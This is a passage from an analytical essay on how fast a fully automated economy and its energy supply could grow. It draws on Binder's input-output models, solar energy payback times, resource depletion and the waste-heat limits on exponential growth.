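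Binder also assumes that each worker needs 10^15 operations per second of computation, which is Carlsmith's central figure. A server with eight H100 chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Binder assumes it performs 30 × 10^15 operations per second, enough to replace about 130 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year. The number of workers is probably too high, because eight H100s perform only about half that many operations per second, even at their 8-bit speed.

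A twofold error makes little difference here. In a separate test, Binder assumes that the robot bodies are ten times as expensive and the computation is ten times as large. Excluding mining costs and construction lags, r falls from 0.79 to 0.46 in the around-the-clock case, which lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. At today's hours of use, the doubling time is only 2.1 years.

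The result is insensitive because most output goes into other things. In the fastest-growing mix, construction makes up about 20 per cent of output (5 per cent today) and machinery 17 per cent (1 per cent today). Robots make up 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. An owner who wanted as many digital minds as possible could start with this mix and later switch more of the factories to making chips. The number of minds would grow faster than r during the switch, and then at r or below.

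The tenfold test doesn't cover the whole range of estimates for h, because Carlsmith's range extends to 10^17 operations per second, a hundred times the central figure. For a rough idea of the effect, suppose that the industry in the one-industry example would otherwise pay wages equal to 30 per cent of its output. Binder estimates that, at Carlsmith's central figure, replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about five cents' worth of data centre, so the industry would need less than 2 per cent more capital. At 10^17, the data centres would cost nearly twice as much as all the other machines, and the growth rate r would fall to about 0.16, a doubling every four and a half years.

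At 10^18, enough for one level 4 emulation, the example economy couldn't grow, because its capital would wear out faster than the economy could replace it. An economy staffed entirely by emulations would therefore need much cheaper computing than today's. One that left most jobs to simpler AI systems could still run some emulations. Binder, commenting as djbinder, accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could greatly slow growth, but expects them to fall soon.

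### Other countries

The American tables could be unusual, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The tables for these countries have only 45 industries, and averaging dissimilar industries together lowers the American rate from 0.61 to 0.54.

Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39, which gives a doubling time of 1.8 years. France has the highest credible rate, 0.68, which gives a doubling time of 1.0 years. Ireland's 1.14 is an accounting effect, because multinationals book profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere. Binder also rejects Britain's 0.92 because of a problem in its capital stock data. The other 16 countries average 0.54.

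This makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk of American accounting. The comparison can't reveal errors that all the countries share, such as a cost that no national statistics office measures. It also leaves out China, for which Binder couldn't find reliable data.

### Worse ores and scarce oil

A growing economy uses up its best deposits first. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today, so miners now process about four times as much rock for each tonne of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would mean mining roughly that much again.

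Binder estimates that the ore would fall to about 0.37 per cent copper after one doubling of the economy. In an economy ten times today's size, miners would mine ore of about 0.15 per cent copper and need more than three times as much capital per tonne. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains of ore, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors would be somewhat larger. Iron, which matters most for machinery, is plentiful.

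Mining is such a small industry that these metal costs together lower r by only about 0.02. But an economy grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings, so this is evidence only about the first few years of growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times its current output. An economy doubling every 14 months would reach that size in under six years.

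Binder largely agrees about oil. He estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the about 1,500 billion barrels that producers can still recover. Expanding it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate.

The headline range includes only a modest allowance for this. Binder doubles the capital that mining and drilling need, which lowers r from 0.79 to 0.70 in the around-the-clock case. He separately calculates lower rates for an all-electric economy: 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power, both at projected 2030 costs and before accounting for construction lags. In his later article, Binder says giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to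 two years than one. For growth that continues beyond the first few doublings with existing technology, an r of about 0.4 seems a better estimate than 0.59 to 0.95.

### Waiting for buildings

A half-built factory produces nothing, and waiting for it costs more in a fast-growing economy. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder explains the effect with a single industry. Let a be its growth rate without delays and L the number of years before new output becomes working capital. The capital that starts work today comes from output produced L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(rL). Its growth rate is therefore

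r = a × e^(−rL)

With a = 0.79 and a delay of six months, r is 0.59. Binder's full model gives almost the same figure, 0.58, when all buildings and equipment take that long.

Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With no delay, doubling a doubles r. But with a delay L of two years, raising a from 0.8 to 1.6 raises r only from 0.38 to 0.54. A society that wanted to grow much faster would have to shorten the delay as well as raise a.

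Builders add materials throughout a project, so the average lag between adding materials and finishing the structure is about half the construction time. Binder's headline range uses a lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which implies that an average structure takes about a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years, and TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than three.

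Slow construction wouldn't change the broad result. If structures have a two-year lag, which corresponds to four years of building, and equipment has a lag of about a month, r is still 0.48 in the around-the-clock case before depletion.

### Starting from today's factories

The Von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no real economy does. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output, compared with 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. The American economy would be like the earlier example with too many machines making steel, except that its surplus capital is mostly in housing, shops and offices.

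In Part 2 of the series, Binder models the change with 71 industries and a rule that people must not become poorer. A planner decides how much each industry produces and where to put new capital, which at first goes mainly into machinery and metals, whose output doubles within months. Electricity takes longest to double, because the economy already uses so much of it and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder concludes that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

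The four-year estimate depends on the assumptions. With plants running around the clock and no construction lags, electricity doubles in 2.4 years. If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Scrapping buildings that people don't need hardly helps, because a house contains little that a factory can use.

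Ignoring this transition could make an estimate of the number of digital minds on a particular date about nine times too high. An economy that grew at 0.59 from the first day of full automation would be about 365 times larger after ten years. If its first doubling took four years and its second took two before it reached that rate, it would be only about 40 times larger, a delay of nearly four years.

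Binder also considers a group of investors who build a separate automated economy inside the ordinary one. They put a share s of national output into it each year, and it reinvests everything it makes. If an economy needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, the automated part becomes as large as the rest after

t = ln(1 + rk/s)/r

years. With r = 0.6 and k = 3, investing 13 per cent of national output gives about four and a half years. Investing 0.1 per cent gives twelve and a half. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 costs only eight extra years, because most of the growth comes from the automated economy's own output. The formula is optimistic in treating money as if it could immediately buy any machine, but it shows that a small start could be enough.

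### Faster ways to make the same things

The methods used in 2017 suit an economy in which workers are expensive and machines can last for decades. Part 3 of the series examines how fast an automated economy could grow if it used different methods, all of which exist now or existed in the past.

The most certain saving comes from not building things that only human workers need, such as offices, canteens and driver's cabs. With construction times close to the fastest achieved, this gives r = 0.88. Binder then adds three less certain changes: running every factory more like the best ones, using cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and using more labour and fewer specialised machines. Together with the first saving, these raise r to between 1.28 and 1.41.

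Rapid growth favors short-lived equipment. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows about a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts thirty years. The machine produces almost all of its output after it has become a negligible part of the economy, so a cheaper machine that wears out sooner is a better investment. How much cheaper it could be is mostly guesswork. The limits Binder uses for each type of equipment are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

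Old production methods provide better evidence of how fast an automated industry could grow. Binder finds that the rate at which the American economy could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. Companies have since replaced workers with machines, so each worker produces more but each unit of output takes more capital. If robots made labour cheap, a steel mill with many workers and few machines could again be the better choice.

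To test this, Binder let a computer choose the cheapest method for each product from the American tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across those years. The value of r was 1.12 when he used only the products he could compare most reliably, in units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removed the costs of having people present. It rose to between 1.69 and 1.84 when he added the less reliable comparisons, better management and cheaper equipment.

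Binder's central estimate is an r between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months. An r of 1.12 has much better support than the upper half of that range. All of these figures leave out depletion, which Binder didn't recalculate for the new methods. Older factories generally burned more fuel per tonne of output, so giving up fossil fuels could slow growth even more than in Part 1.

### Robot factories and fast-breeding organisms

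Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar figure for robot factories and expect much faster growth later. They describe three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who become more productive but remain limited in number. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories that build the robots can double about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology lets extremely small machines build things from the molecular scale up, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks.

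The agreement about robot factories is encouraging, but the estimates aren't fully independent. Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and any estimate based on present technology has to start from similar facts about how much capital industry needs.

The argument that an automated industry could reproduce itself in days or weeks relies on the example of living things, which show that complicated machinery can copy itself quickly. A female fruit fly can lay several hundred eggs, and her young can breed within about two weeks. If 100 of her daughters survived, the formula for human populations, r ≈ ln(R0)/T, would give a doubling time of about two days.

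But a fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. A robot factory could multiply quickly too if someone delivered finished motors and chips to it. Algae are a fairer comparison, because they build themselves from sunlight, water, air and a few minerals. The fastest species double every couple of hours in good conditions.

Binder accepts that biology can copy itself this fast, but denies that anything like algae could power an economy. Algae can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or carry energy over long distances. Nanotechnology might do all three, but it would still need material for storing and moving power, which Binder expects to keep doubling times in the range of weeks unless production can be entirely local. The same problem applies to digital minds, because no organism makes the computers they run on or supplies those computers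 with electricity.

Smaller machines might provide some of the speed without any molecular engineering. An engineer who commented on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that many industrial processes run five times as fast on machines a fifth of the size. With continuous operation and cheaper equipment as well, a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. A small part of an economy of such machines could then make full-sized goods. The engineer notes that ovens and electric motors don't speed up when they shrink. Chipmaking probably wouldn't either, since a wafer spends about three months going through hundreds of steps, and its features are already microscopic.

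The evidence for doubling in weeks is therefore much weaker than the evidence for doubling in about a year. It comes from organisms that make the wrong products and from designs that nobody has built, whereas the one-year figure comes from the measured inputs of working factories.

### What the tables leave out

The largest omission is new technology. Digital researchers would presumably find better production methods, each of which would raise r, so growth could become hyperbolic for a time. Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, which is why he intends his estimates to be conservative.

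Other omissions make growth look easier than it would be. Input-output tables record purchases, but a factory also depends on knowledge that nobody sells, such as how to get good results from a new machine. Even a very capable AI might need several attempts to get a new plant running properly. The tables also describe average conditions, while an expanding industry has to find new sites, water supplies and transport routes when the best ones are already in use.

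Rules and permits could add further delays. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, claims roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The published calculations support this only in part. They include what American factories spent to comply with 2017 rules, such as spending on equipment to clean up smoke. But Part 3 assumes an automated economy would spend no time waiting for permits. If every factory took two years to approve, builders could prepare many applications at once, but each round of expansion would still start later.

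Past growth is another reason to doubt that much higher rates are possible. *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that advanced economies struggle to sustain even 3 per cent a year. Binder replies that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen. He is right that a fixed supply of workers has held back investment until now, and that full automation would remove this limit. But no economy has ever run without workers, so we can't tell from history whether growth would soon reach the next limit.

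Grilo (2026), introducing the same interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. An input-output model can rule out the idea that steel, machinery and construction are inherently too slow for yearly doublings, but it can't predict whether anyone will build fully automated factories or whether their owners will reinvest the output instead of consuming it.

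## How fast the energy supply could reproduce itself

Chips need electricity to run, so the number of digital minds can't grow faster than the energy supply for long unless each mind uses less and less energy. An automated economy running on today's solar panels would take about 17 months to double, because power generation would be the slowest part to reproduce. Much thinner panels, which nobody has yet built, could in principle let the energy supply double in two or three weeks.

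### The power that AI uses now

Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. A gigawatt is about the output of one large power station. If the total was 30 gigawatts, each H100-equivalent then running used roughly one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one mind would also need about a kilowatt, some fifty times as much as a human brain uses.

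The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That is an average of about 3,300 gigawatts, enough for 3.3 billion such minds. Running as many minds as there are humans would take two and a half times as much electricity as the world now uses, unless chips or software became more efficient.

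Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Record computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, so each watt supported about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before.

Ostrovsky reports that the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year. The IEA forecasts that world electricity use will grow by only 3.6 per cent in 2026 and 3.8 per cent in 2027. If both trends continued, AI would need all of the world's electricity in about seven years. AI's power use, like its spending and its use of memory, has grown mostly by taking a larger share of the total.

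Getting that power to a particular site is already difficult. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA reports that gas turbines and transformers are in short supply, and that the number of proposed data centres is straining planning systems and delaying grid connections. Many developers now plan to generate their own power on site, usually from gas. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

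They also find that developers got around the turbine shortage more easily than many people feared, by turning to newer suppliers of on-site equipment. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the three largest turbine makers are expanding production and that an Italian competitor has returned to the American market. On-site power can be very quick to set up. xAI once used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. But the IEA's satellite tracking shows many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage.

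So far, a lack of power seems to have delayed particular sites more than it has slowed growth in the total stock of AI chips. That stock has kept growing quickly, and the memory shortage limits it more than electricity does. Electricity also costs much less than the chips it runs, so owners who can afford the chips can usually pay extra for power.

### Why forecasts of AI's electricity use disagree

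In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA's central projection is that the electricity use of the world's data centres will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or an average of 108 gigawatts in 2030. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the present trend continues. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centres to be adding 84 gigawatts a year by then. These forecasts differ partly because data centres use less power on average than their full capacity, but mostly because the forecasters disagree.

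The energy analyst Amory Lovins thinks such forecasts are usually too high. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), he recalls that the American coal industry predicted in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Investors then built hundreds of unneeded power plants, and by 2025 data centres of every kind used only 4 to 5 per cent of the nation's electricity. Lovins expects that many proposed data centres will never open. In early 2025, Texas's grid operator had requests to connect 99 gigawatts of new demand, more than its grid had ever carried.

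AI's power use has grown quickly since Lovins wrote. Lovins attributed at most about a quarter of data-centre electricity to AI, which would have been around 14 gigawatts in 2025, well below Ostrovsky's figure for mid-2026. Lovins's warning about projects that never open looks more accurate. Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 per cent of planned capacity to come online, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

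The number of digital minds could grow quickly even if a low forecast for electricity proves correct. Lovins says that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year. If that continued, the number of minds could roughly quadruple each year with no increase in AI's total power use.

*AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* argues that the usual forecasts could be too low, because they start from the data centres that companies are building. It starts instead from the amount of human work that AI might do. Its central assumptions are:

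- AI uses 12 million tokens to do an eight-hour day's work.
- A million tokens cost $1.40.
- Running the model accounts for 60 per cent of that price.
- Electricity accounts for 12 per cent of the running cost, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Multiplying these figures gives about 20 kilowatt-hours per working day, or 2.5 kilowatts for eight hours, which is reasonably close to the one kilowatt per mind calculated from chips. At that rate, if AI did half the work of 3.5 billion people who each work 250 days a year, it would use about 8,750 terawatt-hours a year, about nine times the IEA's projection for all data centres in 2030.

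The number of tokens is the weakest part of this estimate. The first version assumed 140 million tokens a day at $5 per million, or 840 kilowatt-hours. The author lowered both figures after a reader pointed to data from real office work, which cut the energy estimate about fortyfold. The estimate could rise again if harder jobs take more tokens. Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that an AI agent can turn one request into many model calls, searches and checks, which estimates of energy per question leave out.

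### Energy payback time

All of these forecasts assume that people build and run the energy industry. Under full automation, the more basic limit is how much energy it takes to build more energy supply.

The energy payback time, T, is the time an energy source takes to deliver as much energy as it took to build. Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives the example of a hypothetical solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days.

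Payback time sets a limit on growth. Suppose there are n panels, each of which took energy E to build and delivers power p, so that T = E/p. Together they deliver np. If all of that energy went into making panels, the number of new panels per day would be np/E, which equals n/T. The fleet therefore can't grow faster than

r ≤ 1/T

For Binder's panel, r can't exceed 0.1 a day, or 36.5 a year. At that rate, the fleet would double every 6.9 days. This is shorter than the payback time because in a large fleet some new panels are finished every day and immediately help to make others. An owner who started with a single panel would wait the full ten days for a second.

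If a share s of the energy is used for anything other than producing panels, including running digital minds, the limit on the growth rate falls to (1 − s)/T. Using half of the energy to run minds would double the shortest possible doubling time, from one week to two for Binder's panel. For a power source that took years to generate as much energy as was used to make it, the same choice would add years to the doubling time.

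### Today's solar panels

Binder calculates payback times for whole industries from the same American input-output tables as before. The figure for power generation includes the electricity used to make steel for a solar farm and the electricity used by the steelmaker's suppliers. The calculation assumes full automation, factories running around the clock and no offices or canteens, and it leaves out construction delays.

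| Industry | Payback with today's energy mix (days) | Payback in an all-electric solar economy (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power generation | 30 | 572 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Computation | 10 | 10 |

Solar panels take 1.6 years to generate as much energy as it takes to build them, so a solar power supply can't grow faster than 0.64 a year. This lowers the maximum growth rate of the whole economy from 1.15 to 0.48 a year and raises its doubling time from seven months to seventeen. A gas power station needs much less equipment for the same output because its fuel already contains the energy, whereas most of the energy a solar farm requires is used before it generates any power. Even so, 0.48 is more than six times the maximum growth rate of the human population.

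The ten days for computation reflect how little computation it takes to make computers, not how quickly one chip plant could build another. Chip plants also need buildings, chemicals and a great deal of electricity, which other industries have to supply.

Binder finds that even completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate of today's economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

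### A solar system designed for speed

Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, but most of their weight helps them survive decades outdoors. A fast-growing economy would have little use for that durability. Binder therefore works out the lightest solar power system that could last one year, using known physics and allowing for decades of engineering progress. He chooses solar because fossil fuels would run out and nuclear plants take a long time to build.

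Most of the saving has to come from using less material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires, and that ratio has hardly improved in decades.

Binder's panel is a sheet of plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night at a sunny site. At that rate, it would take a little over a day to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

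The rest of the system costs more. Solar power stops at night, so the design includes iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and rust it again as they discharge. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion batteries, but they need about a tenth as much material, not counting the ore, which costs almost nothing.

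Long-distance lines need a lot of aluminium and steel. The complete system, with battery storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it, and nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into electrical equipment and lines. A 3,000-kilometre line raises the time to 28 days. Leaving out the batteries doesn't shorten the time over such distances, because the lines then have to carry the whole midday peak and need about two and a half times as much metal.

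Digital minds could avoid much of this cost, because data centres can be built next to their solar panels and exchange data with the rest of the world by cable. They would still need batteries, since chips are too expensive to leave idle every night.

### Why the factories matter

The payback times so far include the energy used directly for materials and assembly, but not the energy needed to build the smelters and factories. This omission hardly matters in today's economy, because the energy used to build a factory is spread over decades of production. It matters more in an economy that doubles every few weeks, because most factories are nearly new and have produced little.

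An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules to produce. After about 16 days, the energy that has gone into its aluminium equals the energy that went into building the cell. Binder calls this period the cell's breakeven time.

If equipment never wore out, its average age in an economy growing at rate r would be 1/r. At 7 per cent a year, that is 14 years, so 16 days is negligible. At r = 20 a year, the average age is 18 days, so the cell adds nearly 90 per cent to the energy needed to make its aluminium.

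Binder does the same for 36 processes. For each one, he multiplies the part of the payback time it accounts for by its breakeven time, and adds the results to get a total, S. The payback time including factories is then T + rS, which gets longer as growth speeds up. Since r can't exceed one divided by the payback time, the fastest possible growth satisfies

r × (T + rS) = 1

For the system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of lines, T is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared. The solution is r = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year. The doubling time rises from 7 days to 13 days.

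Delays further lengthen the time the energy supply takes to reproduce itself, because materials tie up energy while they are smelted or shipped. Binder assumes that most plants take two or three weeks to build, and up to five weeks if they contain furnace linings that would crack if heated quickly. The last column of the table includes these delays.

| Design | Payback time (days) | Doubling time from payback alone (days) | With factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
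| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |

When the calculation includes factories, improving the panels makes much less difference. Leaving out on-site storage cuts the payback time by more than half but the final doubling time by less than a day. Even if every step in the supply chain had to wait twelve more days for deliveries, the fastest doubling times would still be between ten days and a month.

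### How far to trust the result

No company makes this system, and some of its parts are unproven. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in mass production. The best laboratory cells convert 28 per cent of sunlight to electricity, and Binder assumes 25 per cent for whole panels, which is at the top of the range he considers likely. One catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. A simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency slightly, to about 50 per cent.

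A short working life for the panels would also slow growth only slightly, because if the fleet doubled every 16 days, about 93 per cent of the panels would be less than two months old. Durability would matter more after growth stopped, but even then replacing the whole system every year would take only about 3 per cent of its output.

The engineering estimates are harder to check. Binder developed the design with the AI model Claude, which also sized the factories and estimated how long each would take to build. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. To test them, he repeated the calculation using the amounts of equipment American factories had in 2017. Not counting construction delays, the doubling time for the system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of lines rose from 13 days to 32.

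Even if every process took ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, and breakeven times stayed the same, this system could still double in about 12 weeks. That is faster than his central estimate of four to eight months for an automated economy using existing production methods.

Construction times are a more serious weakness. Even Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, many times longer than Binder allows for most plants. Using that figure for every plant in the same calculation raises the doubling time from 16 days to about 32. But at that pace, 38 plants would have to be under construction for every one in operation. There might be enough energy for that, but it would also take a huge number of machine tools, cranes and robots, which an energy calculation doesn't count.

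Materials could run short early. The table compares known reserves, the deposits miners could profitably extract today, with the amounts Binder's system would need. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, so reaching 100 terawatts would take about two and a half doublings.

| Element | Needed for 18 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 terawatts (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) |
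| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 at most |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, would run out before 100 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder expects that engineers could design panels without caesium. Tin and nickel reserves would last to about 500 terawatts, and copper to about 1,100.

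Both total reserves and the speed of mining limit growth. A fleet that doubled every 16 days would grow from 18 to 100 terawatts in 40 days, and mines would have to expand just as fast. The amounts in the table are for a single fleet, and replacing panels that last one year would take the same amounts again every year unless robots recycled the old ones.

Binder's result is an upper limit for one industry. It shows that energy need not stop an automated economy from doubling in weeks, but other industries might be slower. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't be slower, but is much less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. For digital minds, chips are the obvious concern, because Binder's solar power system could double five times in the three months it takes to process a wafer.

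## Where exponential growth would have to stop

If an energy supply doubled every two weeks, after six months it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth, so growth at that pace could only be brief. The time it takes to reach that limit depends on how many doublings remain and how long each one takes, so slower growth could last longer.

The world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, 1.7 per cent more than the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is a continuous rate of about 19 terawatts, which the calculations below round to 20. If power use per mind stays constant, doubling the number of minds doubles the power they need, and the number of doublings left is log₂(power limit / 20 terawatts).

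| Limit | Power (terawatts) | Doublings left | Doubling every 2 weeks | Every year | Every 17 years | Every 87 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste heat becomes a climate problem | 1,000 | 5.6 | 11 weeks | 6 years | 96 years | 490 years |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6 °C | 10,000 | 9.0 | 18 weeks | 9 years | 150 years | 780 years |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 42 °C | 88,000 | 12.1 | 24 weeks | 12 years | 210 years | 1,050 years |
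| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 13.1 | 26 weeks | 13 years | 220 years | 1,140 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 44.1 | 88 weeks | 44 years | 750 years | 3,800 years |

Two weeks is roughly the doubling time of Binder's lightweight solar design, and one year is a typical estimate for automated industry. The last two columns show human growth at the Hutterites' record pace and at today's, assuming each person keeps using about 2,400 watts, the present average.

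Digital minds have somewhat more room to grow than the table suggests, because AI now draws only about 30 gigawatts. Growing from there to 20 terawatts, roughly what the whole world uses now, would take about nine doublings. At one doubling a year, this would delay every limit by about nine years.

Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, does a similar calculation for energy use growing 2.3 per cent a year, close to the average of the past century. It would reach 1,000 terawatts around the year 2200. In just over 400 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth, and in about 1,300 years the Sun's total output. Murphy uses these dates to argue that such growth can't continue, and expects it to stop much sooner.

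*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) judges it very unlikely that physical limits would prevent explosive growth this century, because the economy is still so far from them. Energy use has risen about 30-fold since 1800 and could rise another 50-fold before reaching 1,000 terawatts, though an economy that doubled every year would reach that level in six years.

The dates also assume that growth continues at full speed until it hits the limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth usually slows earlier, because an opposing effect that starts small comes to dominate as the quantity grows. In the standard model of this slowdown, the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left, so it has halved when the population reaches half its maximum. Even so, until it reached 94 per cent of its maximum, a population that began by doubling every year would grow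 faster than the Hutterites did.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, which Earth has to radiate into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. If energy use reached 1,000 terawatts, waste heat would reach 2 watts per square metre, about three-quarters of the roughly 2.7 watts per square metre trapped by the greenhouse gases that people have added.

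To find the warming, Balbi and Lingam balance the heat that Earth receives against the heat it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature. This gives

ΔT/T = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

where T is the surface temperature before the extra heat (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight in space near Earth (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share that Earth reflects (0.3). At 1,000 terawatts, the formula gives 0.6 °C of warming. Balbi and Lingam take 6 °C as a level that might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and 42 °C as the point at which Earth could start to lose its water. They warn that the formula probably underestimates the warming, since it leaves out further changes to the climate that the heat would cause.

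Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed Earth anyway. But dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's reasoning, black panels with perfect efficiency would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Panels that converted a quarter of the sunlight and stood on ground that reflects 30 per cent of it would add 1.2 watts per watt of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear power station. Switching from nuclear to solar power would therefore delay the heat limit by only one or two doublings, unless the panels covered something already dark, such as the ocean.

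Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, predict that if computation keeps growing exponentially, heat will become the main obstacle to AI in the coming decades. They treat solar and wind power as safe, and sketch four paths:

- Without AI, energy use grows with the economy until the climate collapses.
- People use AI to cut waste and spend all the savings on more AI, so total heat stays near today's level.
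- People keep a large part of the savings, and total heat falls.
- AI expands until it uses nearly all the heat that Earth can safely release.

They prefer the second path. They suggest, for example, that better routes for cargo ships could save far more energy than the computation would use.

Zhu and Zhu don't estimate how much heat Earth can safely release, so we can't tell from their argument when growth would reach that limit. Cutting waste wouldn't provide much room for a growing population either. Even if AI eliminated all of today's 20 terawatts, that would free only 2 per cent of the 1,000 terawatts at which heat becomes a problem. Near the limit, a population doubling every year would use up that saving in about eleven days.

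Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, do give a date. They start with present energy use of 633 exajoules a year, assume growth of 15 per cent a year, and find that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Each limit in their paper arrives after

t = k/r

years, where k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present use. For boiling, k is 10.

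The weakest assumption is the growth rate of 15 per cent a year, roughly how fast data centres' electricity use has been growing. Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the world's energy, although data centres used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, or 47 gigawatts. Starting from 47 gigawatts, the same growth would take 107 years to produce enough heat. They also seem to start from 255 kelvin, the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Correcting this smaller error instead brings the date forward by about five years.

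Boiling is also a very late limit to choose. In *The Kelvin Limit*, dshr (2026) objects that people would be unable to live on Earth long before then. If all energy use grew at 15 per cent a year, it would pass 1,000 terawatts in 26 years and 10,000 in 41. The automated economies in the earlier estimates grow much faster, doubling about once a year, and at that rate energy use would reach 10,000 terawatts in nine years.

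### The minimum energy of computation

The table assumes that each mind always needs the same amount of power. More efficient chips would allow more doublings, but physics limits how efficient they can become.

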